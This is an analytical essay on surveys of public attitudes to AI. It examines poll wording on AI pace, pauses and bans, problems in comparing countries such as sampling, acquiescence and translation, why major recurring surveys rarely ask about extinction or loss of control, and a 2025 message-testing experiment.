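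People who say AI is moving "too fast" may be judging its speed by different standards. A teacher may mean that AI is developing faster than her school can write rules for homework, and a retired man may mean faster than he can learn to use it. In Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), almost two-thirds of Australians thought AI was moving too fast, mainly because of concerns about jobs, privacy and criminal misuse. The sponsor campaigns for regulation, so its summary needs checking against its numbers. It says that "most" Australians think the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, but the accompanying figure is 46%.

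Asking whether AI is developing too fast is also a poor substitute for asking whether it should be kept under human control. The AP-NORC poll found that eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control, so at least 16% of respondents must have wanted this without calling the pace too fast.

Changing a question's wording from "too fast" to "faster than expected" can remove the judgement about whether the pace is bad. In March 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. Someone pleased with the progress could give the same answer.

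In late 2025, YouGov asked people in several countries which was more important: effective government regulation, "even if this slows down the development of AI", or that new technology can be developed freely, even if the industry is less regulated. English, Posthofen and colleagues say their study covered almost 25,000 people in 12 countries, but Denmark took part only in the earlier August survey, so this question probably ran in 11. The last column below is 100% minus the percentages for the two answers.

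| Country | Regulation, even if slower | Free development | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Australia | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| Spain | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| United States | 71% | 14% | 15% |
| Germany | 59% | 19% | 22% |
| Romania | 55% | 20% | 25% |

This item is more informative than "too fast" because it specifies who would act and names one drawback, but it still doesn't show that people want AI to slow down. Respondents who choose regulation accept slower development as a side effect, and a woman who wants rules against fake sexual images may not care how quickly AI develops. The results for Spain fit this reading, since 73% of Spaniards preferred regulation even though they were among the most positive publics in the study about AI (37% positive, 20% negative).

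The two answers aren't evenly matched either. The first refers to "effective" regulations, which few people would oppose. The second lists less regulation as a drawback, which adds little because developing a technology freely already implies it. A harder test would describe a drawback of the first answer, such as new medical treatments arriving several years later.

A choice between two answers can also prompt people to pick a side when they have barely formed an opinion. In the Mandate survey that Social Europe discusses, 41% of Germans gave a neutral or "don't know" answer about the merits of AI. In YouGov's survey, only 22% of Germans did not choose between regulation and free development. The questions differed, but some of the Germans who chose a side were probably undecided about AI in general.

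### "Pause" and "ban"

The Politico poll of September 2026 is the only recent multi-country survey covered here with a direct question about a pause. According to Irtafax, respondents in six countries chose between pausing development to reduce the risks, on the grounds that AI is already good enough, and continuing work on more powerful systems because of the benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8%, and support for continuing from 30.6% to 39.8%. Digi24 reports that support for a pause was lowest in Germany and highest in the United Kingdom.

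These shares are well below the 70% who wanted a break in AXA's survey, but opinion hasn't necessarily softened since 2023. In the United States, 48% chose a pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% didn't know. Excluding those who didn't know raises support for a pause to 61% (48 ÷ 79), so the "don't know" option could account for a good part of the gap. Politico's question also included the argument for continuing, which the published versions of AXA's question leave out.

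Respondents who wanted to slow AI development without stopping it had to choose the nearer of Politico's two positions or say that they didn't know. This could be a large group, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published in the same week, summarised its result as Americans wanting to slow AI development but not stop it. When a poll finds that half of a country wants a pause, that half probably includes many people who would have preferred a slowdown if the pollster had offered one.

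Timing could also have affected the answers, because Public First's three days of interviews fell during a burst of publicity. Blaze Media reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, had written in favour of a slowdown after current and former employees of the company warned that AI could kill everyone, and that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed with him. Some respondents may have been repeating what they had just heard from the people who build AI. No one had asked this exact question in the six countries before, so there is no earlier result for comparison.

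American voters of both parties leaned towards a pause, but the margin was much wider on the left. Among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue. Among voters on the left, the figures were 58% and 28%. The share who didn't know was 16% among Trump's voters and 13% among voters on the left, compared with 22% nationally. It must therefore have been above 22% among other Americans, many of whom presumably didn't vote.

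Politico's poll also asked whether people would accept falling behind other countries on AI. Digi24 reports that majorities in several countries found this acceptable if it meant a safer and more responsible approach. Support was no lower than for a pause, even though the question mentioned this drawback. But the question also offered safety in return, which may have made falling behind sound sensible. Trump's voters were more reluctant, with nearly half saying the United States shouldn't give up its lead even if keeping it meant taking risks.

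That question assumes that other countries keep developing AI. A pause that China and the United States both observed would have different downsides from one that Britain observed alone, and a respondent could sensibly support the first and oppose the second. None of the multi-country pace questions described here distinguishes between the two. The published accounts also don't specify who would order the pause, how long it would last or what would have to happen before work resumed.

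The evidence on bans is even more limited, since the few questions about banning superintelligence in Ready Research's database cover a single country. In September 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, so pollsters may soon ask about bans more often. The answers will depend heavily on what the ban covers, because someone who uses a chatbot every day could keep it under a ban on superintelligence but would lose it under a ban on all AI. Social Europe describes public opinion in Mandate's nine countries as a demand for rules, not bans, but people who reject a ban on all AI might still accept one on systems that don't yet exist.

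## Comparing countries: sampling, translation and answering habits

Deltapoll found that 56% of South Koreans and 40% of Germans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. South Koreans could be more afraid of AI catastrophe, but the gap could also come from chance or from differences in whom the pollster reached, how much people had heard about AI, how readily they agree with statements, and how translators worded the question. Some of these effects are large enough to change how countries rank.

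### Sampling error

Chance is the easiest explanation to test. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which commissioned the survey, gives samples of 1,142 in South Korea and 1,164 in Germany. If both were simple random samples, in which every adult has the same chance of selection, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 1,142 + 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 1,164) = 0.0205

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.0 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the true gap would lie between about 12 and 20 points.

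South Korea and Germany were also the highest and lowest of nine countries, and the extremes of a list differ more by chance than two countries picked in advance. Even if opinion were identical everywhere, about two of the 36 possible pairs (36 × 0.05 = 1.8) would differ by more than the margin. A strict correction for 36 comparisons widens the margin to about 6.6 points, still far below the 16-point gap between South Korea and Germany. But with 1,100 interviews in each country, neighbours in a ranking with shares near 50% have to differ by more than 4 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

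These margins are only a guide, because the formula requires knowing each person's chance of being selected. Deltapoll worked online, where pollsters usually draw quota samples from panels of volunteers, and nobody knows how likely any given German was to join a panel and accept the invitation. Quotas can ensure that the sample includes enough women over 60, but not that those who answer surveys for small rewards think like those who don't. Interviewing ten times as many volunteers would shrink the margin but wouldn't reduce any resulting bias.

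Ipsos reports wider margins of error for its online polls than the random-sample formula gives. For 1,000 interviews, Ipsos (2023) states 3.5 points instead of 3.1, equivalent to a design effect of about 1.3. The same design effect would raise the margin for South Korea and Germany from 4.0 to 4.6 points. Chance could explain the whole gap between the two countries only if the design effect were about 16, so bias is the more serious worry.

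### Whom the pollster can reach

In several poorer countries, online samples are more urban, better educated and better connected than the population. The Indian news site afaqs, for example, reported Ipsos' results for India as the views of "Urban Indians". Weighting can't fix this, because even if a pollster in a mostly rural country gives more weight to the few villagers on her panel, they are still villagers with smartphones and time to fill in questionnaires.

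Sampling methods can differ between countries within a single survey. For the 2025 Google survey, Ipsos (2026) interviewed people in 20 countries, including Nigeria, India, Germany and Japan, through its own panels, other companies' panels and river sampling (inviting people while they are using other websites). In the United States it used KnowledgePanel, whose members it recruits by randomly sampling addresses. Comparing Americans with Nigerians in that survey therefore means comparing a randomly recruited panel with online volunteers.

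Indian results need a separate check when compared across Ipsos surveys, because a change in the sample could look like a change in opinion. In its 2023 survey for the Halifax forum, which covered 23,220 adults from 22 September to 6 October, Ipsos interviewed Indians through a different platform, IndiaBus, and set no upper age limit for them. The limit in Canada and Ireland was 74. A year earlier, for the predictions survey, Ipsos had interviewed Indians aged 16 to 74, according to *Predicciones de Global Advisor para 2023* (2022), the Spanish edition of the report.

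The Pew Research Center avoids much of the coverage problem by not relying on the internet. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports interviews with 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States. Pew interviewed people by telephone in 13 of these countries, including Germany, Japan and South Korea. It interviewed people face to face in ten others, including India, Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil, so people without phones could take part. In Australia it used a randomly recruited panel.

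The drawback is that the interview setting differs between countries. Germans are interviewed by telephone and Kenyans in person, where they may find it harder to contradict the interviewer or admit that they find a question silly. Random recruitment also has limits. Pew recruits its US panel from random addresses, but the cumulative response rate was 3% after counting refusals and dropouts at every stage.

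The safest comparisons are between countries with similar internet access that the pollster surveyed in the same way, such as South Korea and Germany or most pairs in Deltapoll's survey. Comparing India with Germany in an online poll is less safe because their internet access differs.

### What people have heard about AI

Pew's interviewers told respondents that AI is designed to learn tasks that people typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, and then asked how much they had heard or read about it.

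| Country | A lot | A little | Nothing at all | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 53% | 36% | 11% | 0% |
| Germany | 51% | 45% | 4% | 0% |
| United States | 47% | 48% | 5% | 0% |
| South Korea | 21% | 57% | 21% | 1% |
| Nigeria | 17% | 44% | 32% | 6% |
| India | 14% | 32% | 35% | 19% |
| Kenya | 12% | 36% | 49% | 4% |

Across the 25 countries, the share who had heard a lot rose with GDP per person, with a correlation of 0.81 (1 would be a perfect match). India and Kenya were the only countries where fewer than half had heard even a little.

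People who have never heard of AI can still answer a question about superintelligence, an extreme version of it. A Kenyan shopkeeper in this position forms her opinion during the interview, and may base it on the frightening words in the question, a film about robots, or what she thinks the interviewer wants to hear.

Two surveys of India show how serious this problem can be. In late 2022, 53% of the Indians in Ipsos' online sample thought a rogue AI program was likely to cause havoc and 33% thought it unlikely, so 86% gave an opinion. More than two years later, after ChatGPT had become famous, Pew found that only 46% of Indians had heard anything about AI. Either Ipsos' respondents were far better informed than most Indians or many of them were judging something they had never heard of, and probably both are true. In either case, the 53% does not describe Indians in general.

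Awareness of AI doesn't obviously explain why more South Koreans than Germans agreed with the extinction statement. Germans were more than twice as likely to have heard a lot about AI. Within South Korea, people who had heard more about AI were also more positive about it. Of those who had heard a lot, 39% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

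Respondents can interpret "a lot" differently. Oddly, South Koreans report much less exposure than the Japanese. Age is part of the explanation, since 52% of South Koreans under 35 had heard a lot, compared with only 6% of those over 50. People in the two countries may also set different standards for claiming to know a subject well.

### The habit of agreeing

Low awareness matters more when the question asks people to agree with a statement. Critics of agree-or-disagree scales usually object that they inflate support, particularly among people who know little about the topic, according to YouGov's introduction to two of its own experiments. *Instrument Bias*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, reports that studies have consistently found more acquiescence among people of low socioeconomic status and in collectivist cultures, which put the group before the individual. An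 agree-or-disagree item about AI catastrophe is therefore likely to overstate belief most in countries where people are poor and have heard little about AI.

Hill and Roberts measured acquiescence bias in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, using 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. For each question, they randomly showed respondents either a statement or its reverse, such as that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump or that he did not. Without acquiescence, the share who agreed with the statement would match the share who disagreed with its reverse, apart from chance. On most questions the shares didn't match, and in some cases the usual wording overstated belief by 40 or 50 percentage points. The bias was also large in China, on subjects unrelated to the Communist Party.

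Hill and Roberts propose a simple correction for the habit of agreeing with statements. It assumes that the habit raises measured belief under one wording by as much as it lowers it under the reversed wording. Suppose 60% of people in one country agree that AI could cause human extinction, but only 20% disagree with the statement that it could not. The average, 40%, is the estimate of real belief, and half the difference, 20 points, is the estimate of the bias. If the figures in another country are 45% and 35%, the average is also 40%. A poll that used only the ordinary wording would therefore report a 15-point gap between two countries with the same estimated belief.

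Acquiescence inflates estimates of rare beliefs the most, proportionally. If 5% of people really expect some disaster and acquiescence adds 10 percentage points, 15% will say yes, and two-thirds of them will be answering out of habit.

None of the multi-country items described here has a published reversed version, but readers can make a rougher check by seeing whether a country is also high or low on unrelated statements in the same survey. In Deltapoll's survey, Japan had the lowest agreement on independent testing and the lowest support for a government-backed safety institute (51%, against 65% in Italy). If Japan is also low on extinction, part of the reason may be that Japanese respondents agree less with everything. Similarly, if the data tables show South Koreans 16 points ahead of Germans on testing as well as on extinction, the extinction gap is not evidence of a difference specific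 to extinction.

An apparent national habit of agreeing with survey statements may also reflect careless answering. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* raises this possibility about Lucid, an American survey platform that Hill and Roberts also used. Low-quality responses have become much more common there, and people who lie about their education to qualify for a survey may click "agree" to finish it quickly. If a country's panels contained many such people, its population would seem more prone to agreeing than it is.

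### Strong answers and missing answers

Some people choose the ends of a scale and others keep to the middle, whatever the subject. In a 17-country survey about AI, Ipsos (2024) also asked whether people were satisfied with their quality of life. In India 47% strongly agreed that they were, compared with 5% in Japan.

Japan also had the largest share of people who strongly disagreed (19%). In total, 24% of Japanese respondents chose one of the two ends of the scale, the same as in Belgium, France and Singapore, compared with 53% in India. Indians therefore did favour the ends of the scale, but the Japanese were no more cautious than Belgians and may instead have been less satisfied.

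Choosing which answers to count can by itself create a gap between countries. In the same question, Americans were almost twice as likely as Singaporeans to strongly agree (33% and 17%), but the shares are 78% and 72% when "somewhat agree" is included. Headlines that compare only people who are "very concerned" about extinction can create a gap in the same way, so it is better to compare the combined share first.

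A country's answering style changes with the scale, so a single measurement of it can't be used to correct every survey. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017) describes experiments in which people gave more extreme answers when the ends of the scale were opposites, such as "Australian" and "Chinese", than when the scale ran from low to high.

"Don't know" answers can also change how countries rank. In Ipsos' predictions for 2023, about 30% of people in Japan but only about 10% in China didn't know whether a rogue AI program would cause havoc. More people expected this in Britain (21%) than in Japan (18%), but among those who gave an opinion, the share was 26% in both countries. Excluding "don't know" answers also shrinks South Korea's lead over the United States from 4 points (29% and 25%) to about half a point.

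How many people leave a question unanswered depends on how the pollster asks it. Pew Research Center usually gives no explicit "don't know" option in its international surveys but lets people skip a question. Many experiments have shown that people skip far less online than when they speak to an interviewer. *The Effects of Interactive Requests*, an online experiment in ten countries, found that follow-up requests from the survey software can also reduce the number of unanswered questions.

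Pew's AI survey shows how unpredictably non-answers vary between countries. When interviewers asked whether AI made people more excited or more concerned, 26% of Indians gave no answer, compared with 1% of Japanese. When they asked whether people trusted their own country to regulate AI, and offered "not sure" as an answer, 21% of Japanese chose it, compared with 3% of Indians. A sensible precaution is to calculate the shares with and without the missing answers, and to disregard any ranking that changes.

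### What the translated question asks

In English, a "rogue" AI program could be one that escaped control through a fault, with no ill will on anyone's part. The Spanish edition of Ipsos's predictions for 2023 calls the program "malintencionado", which means ill-intentioned. A reader in Lima who thinks software can't have intentions might call such an event unlikely, while another might think of criminals who write harmful programs and call it very likely.

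The description of the harm also varies within the Spanish edition. The program causes "daños significativos" (significant damage) on one slide and "un caos significativo" (significant chaos) on another. Both phrases come from the published report. The Spanish questionnaire may have used different words, so confirming what respondents were asked requires checking the questionnaire itself.

The results suggest that the Spanish translation of "rogue" can't explain all the differences between countries. In the six Spanish-speaking countries, the share who called the event likely ranged from 16% in Argentina to 29% in Colombia and Peru. If respondents in all six read the same translation, something else must explain that range. The translation could still have raised or lowered the shares in all six relative to countries where respondents read "rogue".

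Translating "concerned" causes a less obvious problem. Many English speakers hear it as milder than "worried", but Spanish uses "preocupado" for both, so a Spanish speaker may have to report a stronger feeling to give the same answer.

A German translator can render "extinction" as "Aussterben", the gradual dying out of a species, or as "Auslöschung", which suggests that something wipes humanity out. A Korean translator can choose between "myeoljong", the extinction of a species, and "myeolmang", the downfall of a nation or of humankind. All four words could be translated back into English as "extinction", so a second translator checking the text might miss the difference. It is therefore worth checking Deltapoll's German and Korean wordings before attributing the 16-point gap to national character.

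Answer labels need the same care. "Agree" and "somewhat agree" may occupy the same place on a scale, but someone who would choose "agree" might find "somewhat agree" too weak and choose "strongly agree" instead.

All these checks are meant to establish what researchers call measurement equivalence, which means that two people with the same attitude should give the same answer whichever country they live in. The standard statistical tests need several questions about one attitude, because they examine whether the answers are related to each other in the same way in every country. Surveys of catastrophic AI risk usually have only one question on extinction or loss of control, so researchers can't run the tests on them. Adding two or three more questions on the subject would take a few minutes of interview time and make the comparisons much easier to trust.

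### A ranking before and after subtraction

The World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023) singled out India, Indonesia and China for higher concern about AI, based on the rogue-AI item in Ipsos' predictions for 2023. The table ranks countries among the 34 where the item was asked, first by the share of respondents who called rogue AI likely, then by how far that share exceeded the share who expected aliens, and finally by how far it exceeded the share who expected an asteroid strike. An equals sign marks a tie.

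| Country | Rogue AI | Rank | Aliens | Rogue AI minus aliens | Rank after subtracting aliens | Rank after subtracting asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 53% | 1= | 21% | 32 points | 1 | 1 |
| India | 53% | 1= | 43% | 10 points | 16= | 15= |
| Indonesia | 47% | 3 | 22% | 25 points | 2 | 33= |
| China | 36% | 5= | 25% | 11 points | 13= | 15= |
| Germany | 33% | 9 | 17% | 16 points | 5 | 2 |
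| Colombia | 29% | 10= | 26% | 3 points | 30= | 27= |
| South Korea | 29% | 10= | 12% | 17 points | 3= | 3= |
| United States | 25% | 15= | 17% | 8 points | 23 | 15= |
| Hungary | 12% | 34 | 12% | 0 points | 33 | 30= |

India falls from joint first to the middle of the list, and China from joint fifth to joint 13th. Malaysia, which the Forum didn't mention, stays at the top. Colombia and South Korea have the same raw result, but almost as many Colombians expected aliens, while far fewer South Koreans did.

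This subtraction is an illustration, not an accepted correction. It ignores sincere belief in alien visitors and assumes that a readiness to call anything likely adds the same amount to both items.

As in the 2025 edition, Indonesia's result depends on the comparison item. It ranks second after subtracting the alien item but joint last after subtracting the asteroid item, because as many Indonesians expected the asteroid as expected rogue AI. Differences in the middle of the adjusted ranking mean little, since rogue AI leads the alien item by 9 to 13 points in 16 of the 34 countries.

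Germany is 4 points ahead of South Korea on the raw figures, and the two are within a point of each other after either subtraction. In Pew's survey, 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the lowest share in any of the 25 countries, compared with 29% of Germans. South Korea's lead on the extinction statement is too large to be chance, but that is only one statement about priorities, and neither of these other questions shows that South Koreans are more fearful than Germans.

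## Why the large recurring surveys ask about everyday benefits and harms

The largest surveys of attitudes to AI cover dozens of countries and repeat their questions, so they would be the best place to ask about extinction and loss of control. Most include no such questions in their published results. Pollsters seldom explain why they leave a subject out, so readers have to check the possible reasons against the questions the same companies do ask.

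### What the questionnaires contain

The table gives the item closest to catastrophe in each of seven surveys. Stanford HAI is the source for the Ipsos AI Monitor and for the University of Melbourne's study with KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the source for the Eurobarometer, the European Union's survey series, and *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho) is the source for Gallup. A dash means the questionnaire needs to be looked up.

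| Survey | Countries | Main questions about AI | Closest item to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos AI Monitor, 2025 | 30 | Understanding, benefits, trust, jobs, daily life | AI products "make me nervous" (52% agreed) |
| Pew, 2025 | 25 | Awareness, feelings about AI in daily life, trust in regulators | More concerned than excited (median 34%) |
| Google–Ipsos, 2025 | 21 | Use, trust, effects, who benefits, feelings | "Concerned about the risks" (18%) |
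| Gallup World Poll, 2026 | More than 140 | Awareness, use, feelings | Whether AI makes people feel worried |
| Melbourne–KPMG, 2025 | 47 | Use, trust and employers' support at work | — |
| Eurobarometer, 2025 | European Union | AI and robots at work | AI needs careful management (84% agreed) |
| YouGov, August 2025 | 9 | Feelings, use, regulation | AI as a likely cause of human extinction (9% to 16%) |

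In every survey except YouGov's, the questions closest to catastrophic risk record a feeling or a general wish for care, but not the respondent's reason for it. In the Google survey, for example, Ipsos asked people to choose up to three emotions that describe how they feel about AI in five years' time. Overall, 21% chose "scared", ranging from 9% in India to 30% in the United States.

The table shows what pollsters publish, which may not be everything they ask. None of the first 17 questions in the Google results is about extinction, loss of control or the pace of development, but Ipsos published only a selection. Stanford HAI's account of the Melbourne–KPMG study focuses on the workplace, but the study's questionnaire may cover more topics. The questionnaires for the 2026 AI Monitor and the World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, also need to be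 checked.

### Old questions, limited space and cost

Pollsters repeat questions to measure change, which leaves less room for new ones. Gallup comes closest to stating this reason. Lau and Nugroho explain that Gallup plans to compare its results over time, so it needed questions that will stay relevant as AI evolves. But a question about "the end of the human race" would stay relevant longer than most, so this need doesn't explain the focus on everyday benefits and harms. Gallup's definition of AI also names particular tools, which people may have forgotten in ten years.

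The AI Monitor shows that a recurring survey can add statements without losing its trends. Stanford HAI's chart of the Monitor has six statements for 2022 and 11 for 2025. The five that Ipsos added all cover everyday subjects: excitement, discrimination, personal data and whether companies should disclose their use of AI.

The share of Monitor respondents who said AI products make them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in 2025. Part of the rise may come from changes in which countries were surveyed. The rest could reflect fear of unemployment, fake videos or extinction, but the Monitor has no question that would distinguish between these fears.

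It is reasonable to infer that the large recurring surveys focus on everyday benefits and harms because space and money are limited. If an extra item took 15 seconds to answer, it would use about 97 hours of respondents' time across the 23,216 interviews in the 2025 Monitor (23,216 × 15 ÷ 3,600). Ipsos would also have to translate it and check the translations. Long questionnaires tire people, who then answer carelessly or give up.

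Pollsters still choose what to ask in that time. In the Google survey, Ipsos asked about 14 ways of using AI, from writing messages to choosing a career, and eight groups that might benefit from it. It also showed one list of possible uses to only part of the sample, a common way to fit more questions into an interview. A pollster could add a question about catastrophe in the same way.

The explanation is stronger for general surveys in which AI is one topic among many. The report by Poushter and colleagues covers six AI questions from Pew's spring 2025 survey: one on awareness, one on excitement and concern, and four on trust in the respondent's own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI. This selection suits Pew's survey series, which is about how people see the world's governments. A question on extinction would have had to replace one of the six.

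### Who pays for the questions

Several of the surveys have sponsors that sell AI products or advice about them. Ipsos (2026) describes the Google survey as the third in an annual series it has produced for the company. Microsoft is Gallup's partner for the AI questions in the World Poll, and KPMG worked with the University of Melbourne. The title of Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, an article on the 2025 Monitor, suggests that Ipsos is writing for companies. A bank deciding whether to label its chatbot would find it more useful to know that 79% of people want companies to disclose their use of AI than to know the percentage who worry about human extinction.

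The questions about catastrophe came from a different group of sponsors: the British government, a defence conference, Politico and the insurer AXA. Ipsos had no sponsor when it asked about a rogue program. None of these five organisations relies on selling AI systems for its income, which fits the idea that sponsors influence what surveys ask about, although five cases can't prove it.

Two questions on regulation show how much framing can matter. In the Google survey, which ran from 22 September to 10 October 2025, people chose between "protecting industries that may be impacted by AI" through regulation and advancing science and medicine through innovation. Later that year, YouGov asked people to choose between regulating AI effectively, even if that slows it down, and letting it develop freely.

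| Country | Chose regulation, YouGov | Chose regulation, Google–Ipsos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 78% | 46% | 32 points |
| Australia | 76% | 48% | 28 points |
| Spain | 73% | 46% | 27 points |
| United States | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Germany | 59% | 37% | 22 points |

In all five countries, most people chose regulation in YouGov's survey and innovation in Google's. Google's question makes regulation sound like help for threatened businesses and links innovation with medical progress, whereas YouGov's wording leans towards regulation. The results show that a sponsor's report can differ greatly from another pollster's without anyone altering the numbers, but they don't show that Google asked for a flattering question.

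Commercial sponsorship can't fully explain why these surveys leave out catastrophic risk. Pew's report has no question about catastrophe either, although Pew is funded mainly by the Pew Charitable Trusts rather than a technology company and takes no policy positions. The Google survey also includes results unfavourable to technology companies. Across the 21 countries, 43% of people agreed more with the view that these companies are introducing AI irresponsibly, as did 58% of Americans. The evidence supports the view that sponsors influence what a survey covers, but it is only an inference that any sponsor deliberately kept extinction out.

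### What respondents know and can picture

Pollsters describe low awareness more fully than any other difficulty. In the last two months of 2025, before writing the final questions for the World Poll, Gallup held 48 cognitive interviews with users and non-users of AI in four countries: the United Kingdom, India, Colombia and South Africa. In a cognitive interview, an interviewer asks people how they understood a question and arrived at an answer. Most participants took AI to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called every AI tool "ChatGPT". An abstract definition of AI as computers doing things that usually require human thinking confused people more than it helped them.

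What respondents take AI to mean matters more for questions about extinction than for questions about use. A respondent who thinks AI is a program that writes letters may call extinction from AI absurd, even if they would take a question about future military or scientific systems seriously. Lau and Nugroho report that the final definition lists common uses and names tools familiar in each country. That definition suits a question about who uses AI, but a question about catastrophe would also have to mention more capable systems.

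To account for low awareness, Gallup's interviewers first ask whether people have heard of AI, and those who haven't skip the questions on use and attitudes. Gallup also found that many people who knew of AI but didn't use it gave thoughtful answers. An Indian non-user, for instance, explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data.

The same filter would work for a question about extinction, but the pollster would have to publish the share of people who skipped the question, because the result would describe only those who answered. Low awareness is therefore a stated difficulty but a weak reason for leaving catastrophe out altogether. Pollsters already ask poorly informed people hard questions. In the Google survey, 51% said they knew little or nothing about AI tools, but Ipsos still asked everyone what effect AI is having on the way "we identify and treat diseases", and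 only 13% answered "don't know".

Pollsters may also avoid naming extinction because doing so could put the idea into people's heads. This too is an inference, since none of the pollsters here gives it as a reason, although critics did make that complaint about YouGov's first poll on the subject in 2023. Some people raise the idea unprompted. When Gallup's interviewers asked whether AI made participants feel more hopeful or more worried about the future, one South African said "This thing is gonna kill us", because it knows how people think and where they are weak. He was also proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's 15th employee, and uneasy about jobs in his country.

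One man's interview out of 48 can't show how common his fear of being killed is, but it does show how a questionnaire can fail to distinguish that fear from other worries. Gallup dropped the choice between hope and worry because participants objected that they felt both, and replaced it with separate yes-or-no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry. The new format would capture his mixed feelings better, but it would record his fear as a "yes" to worry, the same answer as for a British participant who was worried about jobs for people early in their careers. An open question asking people why they feel worried would separate the two without suggesting extinction to anyone.

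Pollsters may also doubt that people have settled views on events that are remote or hard to imagine, and research on question wording gives them good reason to. In the American polls of 2023, the share of people who dismissed extinction from AI changed greatly when they had to give a number instead of choosing a phrase.

But pollsters don't apply this doubt consistently. The AI Monitor includes a statement about how AI will change daily life over the next three to five years. Elon University asked Americans how AI will have affected human empathy, curiosity and judgement by 2035. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a forecasting project, asked members of the public how likely AI is to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous questions in mathematics. Few people can have had a settled view on that before the interview. Uncertainty about what people really think is a reason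 to offer "don't know" and test several wordings, and it applies to many questions that pollsters already ask.

The last explanation is that pollsters think present harms matter more, though no pollster discussed here has said so. The case for this view is partly sound. Governments are writing rules on AI at work and in schools now, and respondents can draw on experience when they answer. Answers about harms that have already happened are also easier to check against other evidence, such as employment records. But extinction would affect everyone, and a pollster who thinks it improbable could still want to know how many people disagree.

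### The message test of October 2025

In an American experiment that tested messages meant to make people act on AI, existential risk was the weakest of six themes. This result might seem to explain why the large recurring surveys ask about everyday benefits and harms. Trippenbach and colleagues, who ran the experiment, work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want stronger public demand for policies that reduce AI risks, including catastrophic ones, yet their finding counts against the message that campaigners have used most.

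The survey questioned 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025, through an online service that drew on five panels. The results were weighted by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. The survey tested 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction, to find which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

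The method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In each of 15 rounds, a respondent sees four of the 18 messages and picks the most and least compelling. Each message appears about 3.3 times per person and roughly 3,500 times in the whole survey. A simple score subtracts the number of times people chose a message as least compelling from the number of times they chose it as most compelling, then divides by the number of times it appeared. A message that people chose as most compelling 1,000 times and least compelling 600 times out of 3,500 would score 0.11.

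Messages about jobs ranked as the most persuasive, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest average. The abstract overstates this result by calling existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics". It ranked last or second to last for most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

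MaxDiff's main advantage over ratings is that respondents can't praise every message, but its scores are only relative. Every round produces one best and one worst choice, so the wins and losses across all 18 messages cancel out, and some theme must come last. If the jobs messages would persuade 90% of people in one country to sign a petition and the existential messages 80%, while the figures in another country were 5% and 1%, the ranking could be the same in both. Yet far more people would sign in the first country, whichever message they saw.

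The comparison between themes also depends on just three messages per theme. One mental health message described a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real. It did so badly that it pulled down the average for the theme. Without it, the average was about zero, meaning that people chose the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Different messages about extinction might likewise have done better or worse. Trippenbach and colleagues tried to limit this problem by keeping the messages similar in length, and concluded that the theme mattered more than how a message presented it.

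Weapons of mass destruction did better as a theme than inequality, an everyday harm. An attack with a biological weapon could be both catastrophic and concrete, because it would kill on a large scale but people can picture how it would happen. The existential messages may therefore have done worse because they lacked detail about how AI would kill people, as well as because of the size of the threat. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest instead that current fears about global security raised the score for weapons of mass destruction.

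They also offer psychological reasons for the weakness of existential messages. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with events unconnected to their own lives. The experiment didn't test these reasons, since it measured only which messages people preferred. Its results also fit poorly with the first reason. In focus groups, participants who discussed children and AI repeatedly cited Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine as examples of the worst outcomes. Raine died by suicide, and his family's lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot was in the news that summer. Messages about children still did well, so the thought of death doesn't always put people off, although a parent may find it easier to act on the danger to a child than to think about her own death.

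The experiment is useful evidence for campaigners that it works better to open with jobs or children than with extinction, at least among Americans in one week of 2025. It is less useful to pollsters deciding what to measure, because respondents never reported how likely they thought extinction was or how much it worried them. Someone could put the chance of extinction at 20% and still choose a message about children's safety, because they think a petition could change the law on children's safety but would be useless against extinction.

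In the same paper, Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. One of the polls they cite for this is Seismic's own June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (France, Germany, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States). In that survey, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. So concern about losing control is roughly as common as concern about the everyday harms that work better in a campaign. If Seismic's questionnaire has a loss-of-control item, the survey belongs in the earlier table of multi-country surveys, and its full report should give the wording.

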